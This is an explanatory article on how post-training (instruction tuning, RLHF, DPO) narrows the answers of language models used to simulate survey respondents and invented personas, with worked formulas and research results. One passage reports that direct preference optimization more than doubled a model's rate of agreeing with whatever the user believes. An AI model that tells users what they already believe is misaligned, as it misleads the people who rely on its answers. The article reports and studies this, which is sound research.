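# How instruction tuning and preference training distort language models as simulators of people

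## How language models are trained and used to simulate people

A language model is a program that predicts text. In recent years, researchers have used large language models as stand-ins for people. They describe a person to the model, give it a survey question or an experimental task, and treat its reply as evidence of how such a person would respond. Companies similarly test chatbots against simulated customers. The value of these simulations depends on *simulation fidelity*, which is how closely the model's responses match those of the real people it stands for.

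Most language models used to simulate people are assistants. To build one, a developer first trains a *base model*, which only predicts the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Further rounds of training, called *post-training*, then make it helpful and accurate, and the result is a *tuned model*. Because survey respondents are often neither helpful nor accurate, researchers suspect that post-training makes models worse at simulating them.

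### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how the preceding text changes these probabilities. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is unlikely, and replacing "come" with "eat" reverses this.

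Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that came next in the documents. This is usually measured by the *log-likelihood*, the sum over tokens of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that occurred. The log-likelihood is at most zero, and it falls as the model assigns less probability to what people wrote. This objective favours a true sentence over a false one only to the extent that people in that context tend to write the true one.

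Those documents have a vast number of authors. To predict the next line of a sermon or a football forum, a model has to pick up from the earlier lines what sort of person is probably writing. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, expresses this as a mixture:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the text so far, and z is everything about the unseen author that affects the utterance, such as identity, beliefs and intentions. The prediction averages over possible authors, weighted by how probable the context makes each one. Kang calls this a "mixture of voices". The argument holds in an idealised limit where the data are representative and training has fully converged. Kang claims only that the network behaves as if it tracked the speaker, not that it computes z explicitly. The assumption of representative data is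 the weak point, because the people who write most on the internet do not represent the population of any country.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the base model as a simulator and the characters it generates as *simulacra*, a framing that online writers on AI had developed the year before. They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks it to reveal the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. On their account, characters work the same way. At any point the model carries a distribution over all the characters who fit the text so far, and each generated token narrows it. The model simulates the text step by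 step, and a character such as a retired nurse is a pattern in that text. The network need not contain a small running model of the nurse.

A raw base model makes a poor assistant because it continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties, as a web page might.

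### What each stage of post-training rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, starts from the mismatch between the objective of predicting the next token of a web page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers still broadly follow its training method, with a later stage added.

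The first stage is *instruction tuning*. OpenAI had a team of 40 contractors write example responses to prompts, and trained the model on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The model can keep the base model's training objective, which is to predict text, but the text is now a narrow set of good answers instead of writing by all kinds of people. Lambert describes this stage as teaching the model format and preparing it to follow instructions.

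*Preference training* comes next. The contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model to produce responses that judges prefer. In OpenAI's case, Ouyang and colleagues say, those preferences were mostly the contractors' and their own, and not "any broader notion of 'human values'". The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter base model.

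Preference training no longer requires a person to judge the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO stage of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In 125,000 of its training pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the "preferred" response and a very small one wrote the "rejected" response. The labels were based on model size, and no one compared the two texts.

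The most recent addition is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the output. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, lists the typical checks as a unit test for code, an exact match with a known answer, and a numerical score. This stage produces reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Olmo 3 Think models, which were trained through all three stages in turn and write out a long chain of reasoning before the final answer.

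No step in this sequence rewards a model for resembling a population. If one person in ten would give a certain answer, the model gets no reward for giving it one time in ten. Any fidelity a tuned model has must therefore be left over from base training or be a by-product of tuning. Such by-products can be useful, because playing a described person on request is a case of following an instruction.

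### Surveys, experiments, individuals and users

The best-known early demonstration of simulated survey respondents is by Argyle and colleagues, who used the original GPT-3, a base model. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, they wrote a short first-person backstory from the participant's survey answers, including race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then measured the probability that the model would continue "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. They call the result a *silicon sample*. They based the backstories on a real national sample so that each kind of person would appear in the right proportion, which would not be true of internet text. The model was needed only to estimate how likely each kind of person was to vote for each candidate.

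Averaged over the sample, the model's estimate of Mitt Romney's vote share in 2012 was 39.1 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent among the human respondents. Its estimate for Donald Trump was 43.2 per cent in 2016, compared with 47.7 per cent among respondents, and 47.2 per cent in 2020, compared with 41.2 per cent. The 2020 election took place later than anything in the model's training text. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-3 list four words describing each party's supporters, as people had done in an earlier survey by another team. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's.

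Argyle and colleagues coined the term *algorithmic fidelity* for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background inside a model mirror those in human subgroups. The voting result, however, depends heavily on the backstories, which included party and ideology. Among strong partisans, the model's vote matched the respondent's 97 per cent of the time in every year. Among pure independents, it matched 59, 62 and 53 per cent of the time, the last barely better than chance.

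Experiments are harder to simulate, because people's behaviour sometimes contradicts their answers to questions. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) reran four classic studies on a range of GPT models: the Ultimatum Game, in which a player accepts or refuses an offered share of some money; a test of confusing but grammatical sentences; Stanley Milgram's study of obedience; and a task in which a crowd estimates obscure quantities. The simulated participants differed only in title and surname. Because the models' training data probably included descriptions of the original studies, they wrote new material for three of the four. The largest model reproduced the known findings in all but the estimation task, where many participants simulated by the newer models gave exactly correct figures.

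Other projects try to simulate particular people. They use a person's own account, such as an interview or questionnaire answers, and test whether the model answers new questions as that person does. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on simulating individuals from self-reports in this way.

Finally, simulated users talk to an AI assistant so that its developers can test or train it without recruiting people. Because the conversation develops turn by turn, fidelity includes whether simulated users resist, ask for clarification or give up as real ones would. An assistant trained with unrealistic users adapts to them, so errors in the simulation can carry over to the assistant's behavior. Much of the appeal of all these uses of simulation is their low cost. Kang puts the price of human participants on commercial platforms at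 $18 to $61 an hour, and of a simulated persona at about two cents.

### One question, asked two ways

To ask a base model a survey question, a researcher writes the beginning of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. Suppose the question is whether the city should keep its new bus lanes, and the options are (A) keep them, (B) remove them, and (C) no opinion. The document might open as the transcript of a telephone survey in Ohio, introduce the respondent as a 58-year-old retired nurse, give the question and its three options, and break off after "Her answer was". The model then completes the document. Aher and colleagues used this style even for judgments about grammar, ending the text with "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was" and leaving the next word to the model.

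With a tuned model, the researcher usually gives an instruction called a *persona prompt*, such as "Answer as a 58-year-old retired nurse from Ohio, and reply with one letter," followed by the question. Software wraps these texts in special markers that record who is speaking, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's letter therefore appears where the assistant's good answers appeared throughout post-training. The most likely source of the next token is now an assistant imitating a nurse, whereas in the document it was a nurse.

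### From a model to a distribution of answers

A survey yields percentages, so a single reply is not enough. Researchers obtain a distribution in three ways.

Researchers can read the *token probabilities* directly, taking the model's probability for "A", "B" and "C" where the answer belongs. The model usually gives some probability to other continuations too, so Aher and colleagues divide each option's probability by the total for all valid options. They call this total the validity rate, and they reworded prompts until it was close to 1 before looking at any results. Dividing by it gives the same percentages as an unlimited number of simulated respondents would.

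*Repeated sampling* approximates the same distribution by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 draws, the estimate of a true share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A sampling temperature below 1 makes the most likely answers even more likely, which can account for some of the missing variety in a simulated sample. At 0.7, the value Argyle and colleagues used, a model with underlying probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent would return those answers roughly 69, 26 and 5 per cent of the time.

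The remaining method is to ask the model for a *verbalized distribution*, such as the percentage of retired nurses in Ohio who would choose each option. The model then estimates the group's answers instead of role-playing a member, and its estimate can be good even when its role-played answers are all the same. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark of 20 survey and experimental datasets, that verbalized distributions consistently beat token probabilities for tuned models. They therefore used verbalized distributions for tuned models and token probabilities for base models. This gives each kind of model its best method, but a difference in scores between a base model and a tuned one then mixes the effect of training with the effect of the method.

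Suppose now that real people split 60/30/10 on the bus lanes and the model 90/8/2. The model has the most popular answer right. The *total variation distance* (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences, shows how much it has wrong:

TVD = ½ (|0.60 − 0.90| + |0.30 − 0.08| + |0.10 − 0.02|) = 0.30

Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. A TVD of 0.3 means that 30 of every 100 answers in one distribution would have to change for it to match the other.

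*Response entropy* measures how widely answers are spread across the options. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, and with three options it ranges from 0 bits, when everyone gives the same answer, to about 1.58 bits, when the answers are split equally. The people in the example score 1.30 bits and the model scores 0.54, so the model shows far more consensus than exists. Entropy alone does not measure fidelity, because a model that split 10/30/60 would match the human entropy exactly while reversing which answers are most and least popular.

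Log-likelihood, applied to answers, penalizes a model for being confidently wrong. With natural logarithms, the 90/8/2 model averages −1.21 per real respondent, and a model with the true percentages would average −0.90. Most of the shortfall comes from people who wanted the lanes removed, an answer to which the model had given little probability. The measure also works on free text, which has no fixed list of options, so it is useful for judging simulated conversation.

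### Populations and individuals

A model that better matches a population's distribution of answers can be worse at predicting individual answers. Suppose a researcher knows only that the group splits 60/30/10. A model that draws its answers in those proportions reproduces the group's distribution, but it matches a respondent's answer only 46 per cent of the time on average (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A model that always answers "keep" matches 60 per cent of respondents but has a TVD of 0.40, worse than the 90/8/2 model. Training that rewards the single best answer pushes models towards always giving the most common answer. That may be acceptable for predicting one person's reply, but it badly distorts survey results.

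Argyle and colleagues state that algorithmic fidelity "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual". Better information about each person reduces the conflict, because the right answer then varies between respondents. The conflict disappears only if the information determines every answer. It did so for strong partisans choosing a president and for few others.

### Isolating the effect of post-training

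Language models' simulations of people fail in many ways. The central question is how much of this failure comes from post-training rather than from the training data, the prompt or the limits of language models in general. Kang argues that researchers have repeatedly tested only tuned models and reported the failures as failures of "language models".

The cleanest test of tuning's effects compares a base model with its own tuned version. The two share an architecture, size and pretraining text, so those cannot explain a difference between them. Comparing GPT-3 with a current assistant does not rule out those explanations. Where a developer publishes the model after every stage, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, the comparison can also show which stage caused a difference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses this approach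 to trace the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of such agreement more than doubled after direct preference optimization (DPO) and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version does not perfectly isolate the effect of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the second of the three stages of Olmo 3's base training. Its base model was therefore already trained on some of what post-training teaches, so the comparison may understate the effect. If a researcher gives the base model a document and the tuned model a chat, the prompts differ as well as the training. The comparison is impossible for many models, including Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size in 2025, because their developers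 never released the base versions.

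## How preference training concentrates a model's outputs

Preference training can turn a modest majority among a base model's answers into near-unanimity in the tuned model, even when the training works perfectly. A short formula for this ideal case shows how it happens.

### The formula for the tuned distribution

In RLHF, developers train a model to earn reward without moving too far from where it started. For a given prompt, the training maximizes

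J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a response, π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to it, and R(y) is the reward model's score for it. E_π[R(y)] is the average score of the trained model's responses. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a fixed copy of the model that training started from. In practice that model has usually been instruction-tuned already, but for simplicity the examples below start from a base model. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

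The distribution that maximizes J is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

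Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π*. Training therefore pulls the model towards the target π*, which is the reference distribution "tilted" towards high reward. DPO has the same target because it is derived by solving this formula for the reward.

Suppose a base model splits 60/40 between two answers, and the more likely answer earns 1 more unit of reward. The formula multiplies the initial odds of 1.5 to 1 by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the odds become about 4 to 1, a split of 80/20. With β = 0.25, they become about 82 to 1, a split of 99/1. Because the effect is exponential, even a small difference in reward can change the odds greatly when β is small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1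 makes one of two initially equal answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the KL penalty *prevents* mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on one or a few answers where many are plausible. It splits the penalty into a bonus for entropy and a pull towards the reference model, and proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that had some under the reference model. This is true but of little use to a pollster, because that probability can be very small. In the 99/1 case, a sample of 1,000 simulated respondents would contain about ten dissenters, compared with 400 from the base model.

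### Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

A *mode* is a peak in a distribution, such as a popular answer or a cluster of similar ones. On a common account, base training and instruction tuning cover all the modes in their data, while reinforcement learning concentrates on one. Lambert connects this difference to the two directions of the KL divergence. Supervised training minimizes the *forward* divergence, KL(target ‖ model), which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the target. Reinforcement learning minimizes the *reverse* divergence, KL(model ‖ target), which averages over the model's own outputs. *TMPO* (2026) points out that an answer the model never gives adds nothing to that average.

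However, a model that drops an answer still has a reverse divergence above zero, the value it would have if it matched the target exactly. If the target is 60/40 and the model always gives the majority answer, the reverse divergence is log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. GX-Chen and colleagues base their objection on this. The textbook contrast between the two divergences comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks. The curve has to either stretch over both or cover only one. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so fully minimizing either divergence would reproduce the target.

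They therefore attribute collapse to the target itself. If rewards differ and β is small, the target has one dominant peak, and a perfect optimizer will find it. If two answers earn equal reward, the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them whatever the value of β, so an answer that was rarer than an equally good one stays rarer. Penalizing the forward divergence from the reference model gives a different target, but in their simulations it could also have one peak or several, depending on β. *The Choice of Divergence (2026)* disagrees, arguing that alternative divergences are a neglected remedy for lost diversity.

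GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for each. Under standard training, across many values of β, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. Under the formula, equal rewards would leave the original ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged, so the formula explains this collapse only if that ratio was already extreme.

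The path that training takes may explain the rest. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when a model learns from its own samples, frequent answers receive larger updates. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent and everything else is wrong. Both beat the average reward by the same amount, but their equation multiplies each answer's update by its current probability, so the more common answer's lead grows. This happens only if some answers earn less than others, since otherwise none beats the average. The equation also omits the KL penalty, which pulls the ratio of the two probabilities back. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of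 actions and found that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm kept both groups whenever the penalty was present.

Dymetman argues that the mode-seeking account may still apply to real models because they cannot represent every target exactly. In one example, three of five possible outputs are valid, and the ideal distribution gives them probabilities of 20, 44 and 36 per cent. One candidate is close to that ideal, with a TVD of 0.07, but 7 per cent of its outputs are invalid. Another puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single answer and has a TVD of 0.54, but only 2 per cent of its outputs are invalid. When β is small enough, the objective ranks the second candidate higher. The target therefore explains narrowing well where rewards differ, as they usually do in preference training, but the model's limits and the path of learning matter more where rewards tie, as they often do when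 a program checks the answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy raises the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, until all good answers are equally likely. That suits drug discovery, one of their test cases, but a simulator needs the right proportions, and this remedy would turn a population's 60/40 split into 50/50. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a known two-peaked target can be made the exact optimum by a reward that is positive for outputs the reference model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. *MaD-RL* (2026) similarly computes rewards by comparing the frequencies of a model's sampled answers with a known target. Reinforcement learning can therefore preserve disagreement, but only if the reward specifies how much there should be.

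### Preference collapse

Ordinary preference data contain information about proportions, because annotators disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 per cent in two earlier projects with trained labellers. They show that RLHF generally does not pass such disagreement on to the model, even with a perfect reward model.

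Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

If 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer a to answer b, the reward for a is higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Without a KL penalty, a model that maximizes reward always gives answer a, and would do so even if annotators split 51/49. With a penalty of weight β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds. If the reference is a base model that splits 60/40 and the annotators also split 60/40, the tuned model splits 69/31, because the majority preference is counted once in the base model and again in the reward. With β = 0.25, it splits 88/12.

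Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually disregards a minority preference. It arises when the reference model gives one answer nearly all the probability. If the reference split is 99/1 and annotators are evenly divided, the tuned model stays at 99/1. In tests on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which usually makes a long response far less likely than a short one.

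Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the entropy of the model's responses. The optimal probability of a response y is then proportional to exp(R(y)), which reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split exactly. Applying this method directly to text made OPT-1.3B stop producing readable sentences, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over them. A revised version applies the bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns reasonably high probability. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent on OPT-1.3B, each measured at one choice of settings.

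The correction did not make the outputs more varied. In the Llama setting behind the 29 per cent figure, entropy fell from 1.05 under standard RLHF to 0.79, and average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. Even a perfect match to annotators' preferences would be the wrong target for simulation, because annotators judge which response is better. Seventy per cent of them may prefer a patient explanation even when most people would write a curt reply.

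### Why one reward cannot carry disagreement

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single number, fitted to the pooled choices of all annotators. Two populations with different views can therefore produce the same rewards. For example, when one population compares two answers about bus lanes, 60 per cent of people always choose "keep" and 40 per cent always choose "remove". In the other population, everyone is nearly indifferent and chooses "keep" six times in ten. Both produce the same 60/40 data and the same reward difference of 0.41, so the reward cannot be used to tell whether people disagree with one another or are individually undecided, or which people hold which view.

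This may be an acceptable compromise for an assistant that must give everyone the same reply. A simulator needs the missing information, because a cyclist and a delivery driver should answer differently. A persona prompt can describe the person, but the reward would help only if it reflected the preferences of similar people. Xiao and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Chakraborty and colleagues on how badly a single reward function fits diverse preferences.

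### The stage at which diversity disappears

Early experiments suggested that reinforcement learning is the step that reduces variety. Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied the stages of fine-tuning and found that RLHF reduced diversity among responses to one prompt and across prompts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that supervised and reward-based steps affect different kinds of diversity. Other researchers attributed the loss of diversity in storytelling to DPO and the loss in reasoning to supervised training.

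Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suggest that these findings conflict partly because the training data differed. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 (the base model and several lines of models trained from it) on 15 tasks, drawing 16 responses to each prompt. They measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between responses, using a text-comparison model. The table gives the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

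| Line of models | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (chat) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of diversity came from supervised training, the supposedly mode-covering step. This makes sense because supervised training covers only the modes in its data. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by only two other models. The Instruct models started from the instruction-tuned Think model, then trained on text from more sources. They regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity, which left more for DPO to remove.

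The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning need not cause a general collapse in diversity, but it does not rule out preference training as a cause. The RL-Zero models learned mainly from checkable tasks such as mathematics and code, and they received no reward signal for creative writing, where their diversity barely changed. Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their written reasoning at the time of use, which lowered accuracy but did not restore diversity.

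Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop remained on a programming test and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. Opinion surveys have no incorrect answers, so any loss of variety there makes the simulation less faithful.

Varied wording can hide a loss of semantic diversity. On creative writing prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, the Think model lost 78 per cent of its semantic diversity, but its responses still often contradicted one another, whereas the Instruct model's responses also converged in stance. Convergence in stance matters more for a simulated survey than similar phrasing does.

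### Narrowing a distribution and moving its peak

Preference training can make the most common answer more common, or it can make a different answer the most common. In the earlier example, the base model splits 60/40 and β = 1. If the majority answer gets the extra unit of reward, the split becomes 80/20, response entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.72 bits, and the TVD from the original is 0.20. If the minority answer gets it instead, the split becomes 36/64, so the original minority answer is now the more common one. Entropy barely changes, at 0.94 bits, but the TVD is larger, at 0.24.

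The two distortions also respond differently to sampling temperature. Raising the temperature to about 3.5 would turn 80/20 back into 60/40, but no temperature can do the same for 36/64, because higher temperatures only push the split towards 50/50. In free text, even simple narrowing is hard to reverse this way, because a higher temperature also makes nonsensical words more likely.

Preference training distorts a model's outputs differently depending on what annotators reward. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, argue that evaluators approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate responses, whereas people in strategic situations also bluff and retaliate. Where most people don't behave in the approved way, rewarding such responses moves the peak of the model's output distribution away from typical human behaviour.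 Annotators who favour familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias, give extra reward to answers that are already common, which narrows the distribution around its existing peak.

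## Typicality bias and the sameness of invented personas

A researcher who wants to simulate a thousand respondents needs a thousand personas. Some researchers take them from a census or a survey. Others ask a language model to invent them, which is inexpensive and supplies details that a census lacks, such as hobbies and habits. Tuned models tend to invent the same few people, even though a request to invent a nurse from Ohio has no correct answer and gives a model no reason to favour one nurse over another.

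### How equally good answers become unequal

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of this sameness to the annotators who supply preference data. Psychologists have found that people like things they have met before, and that text which is easy to process strikes them as truer and better. An annotator with these tendencies would rate a familiar-sounding response above an equally good but unusual one. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias*. They use the base model's own probability for a response as a measure of its familiarity, and write the reward as

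R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where R_true is the response's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training multiplies the base probability by exp(R(y)/β), as the previous section explained. The bias contributes exp(α log π_ref(y)/β) to that factor, which equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The tuned distribution is therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(R_true(y)/β)

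Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant and cancels out, leaving the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a base model names its invented nurses Linda 50 per cent of the time, Susan 30 per cent and Denise 20 per cent. If α equals β, the power is 2, so each probability is squared. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives about 66, 24 and 11 per cent. If α is three times β, the power is 4 and the shares become about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. This can happen even if no annotator thinks Linda is a better name, because a slight preference for the familiar is enough to cause it.

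### Evidence for the bias

To test for typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. On average, the response to which a base model assigned higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base.

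The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and a base model may assign higher probability to clear prose, so α could partly reflect real differences in quality. The estimate also uses log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. Putting 0.57 straight into 1 + α/β would therefore overstate the sharpening of long responses.

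Biased preference data also cannot explain losses that occur before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the semantic diversity of poems written by Tulu 3 70B, an open model, at each stage of its training. The base model scored 45.4 per cent, the instruction-tuned model 20.8 per cent and the model after DPO 10.8 per cent. More than half of the diversity was lost before preference training began, which fits what Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3.

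### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *Verbalized Sampling*, needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is a stock joke when the prompt requests one joke, but a spread of jokes that may resemble the base model's own when it requests a distribution. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to the frequencies of the state names in RedPajama, a large open collection of training text. When asked directly for one state, the model kept naming a few, such as California and Texas.

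In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. With Tulu 3 after DPO, it kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with less than a quarter for direct prompting.

The experiment closest to simulating people used PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. The models played the person being persuaded, following a description of the original participant, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. At each turn the model proposed several replies with probabilities, and software picked one. This produced a distribution of donations closer to the human one than direct prompting did. In the role of the person being persuaded, GPT-4.1 did as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations from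 PersuasionForGood, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer than the fine-tuned model to the median human donation.

Verbalized Sampling also changed the conversations. In one example, direct prompting produced a donor who readily agreed to give about $5. With Verbalized Sampling, the donor first refused, then offered ten cents, and finally kept the full $2 payment because groceries were expensive. The simulated donors still wrote more complex sentences than real donors did. Some of the remaining difference may come from the persuader, which was a person in the original conversations and a model in the simulated ones.

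### Whether the probabilities matter

Verbalized Sampling asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) explains that asking for several answers should help even without the probabilities, because earlier answers stay in the context and the model can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues included a plain request for a list in a study where people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

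| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, but for poems and stories, most of the gain appeared only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no such advantage. Their measure adds up the quality scores of all the distinct answers a model gives and divides by the best possible total. On open-ended questions with 200 answers each, GPT-4o scored 24.8 per cent when asked to list every answer it could think of, and 19.6 per cent when asked for probabilities as well. Llama 8B scored 26.1 and 23.8 per cent. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, asking for probabilities slightly raised Llama's scores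 at most list lengths and lowered GPT-4o's. With a prompt closer to Zhang and colleagues' original wording, adding probabilities raised both models' scores on the open-ended questions by up to one percentage point, but the scores stayed below those from the plain list request. The wording of the request seems to matter more than whether it asks for probabilities.

Increasing variety can also lower quality. Liu and colleagues found that answers got worse as a list grew longer. In *Creative Priming* (2026), Verbalized Sampling with an instruction to sample unlikely responses lowered a judge's quality score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4.

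For brainstorming, then, a plain list may work as well as one with stated probabilities. But a pollster simulating a population needs to know which answers are common and which are rare, and Liu and colleagues' measure scores both equally if they are of equal quality. Stated probabilities at least provide an estimate of how common each answer is. Even an accurate estimate of the base model's distribution can misrepresent the population, however, because how often a state appears in web text is a poor guide to how many people live there.

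### The same few names

Names are the easiest part of an invented person to count. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages under various prompts. On average, a model given an ordinary prompt used its most common name for more than a fifth of its characters. Two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3 per cent of the time.

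Names such as Elara and Elias recurred across models and languages, although few parents choose them. The models' five most frequent names overlapped with the five most popular in civil records only in French, where both lists included Leo. That was the name of 16.6 per cent of the generated characters and 0.7 per cent of real babies.

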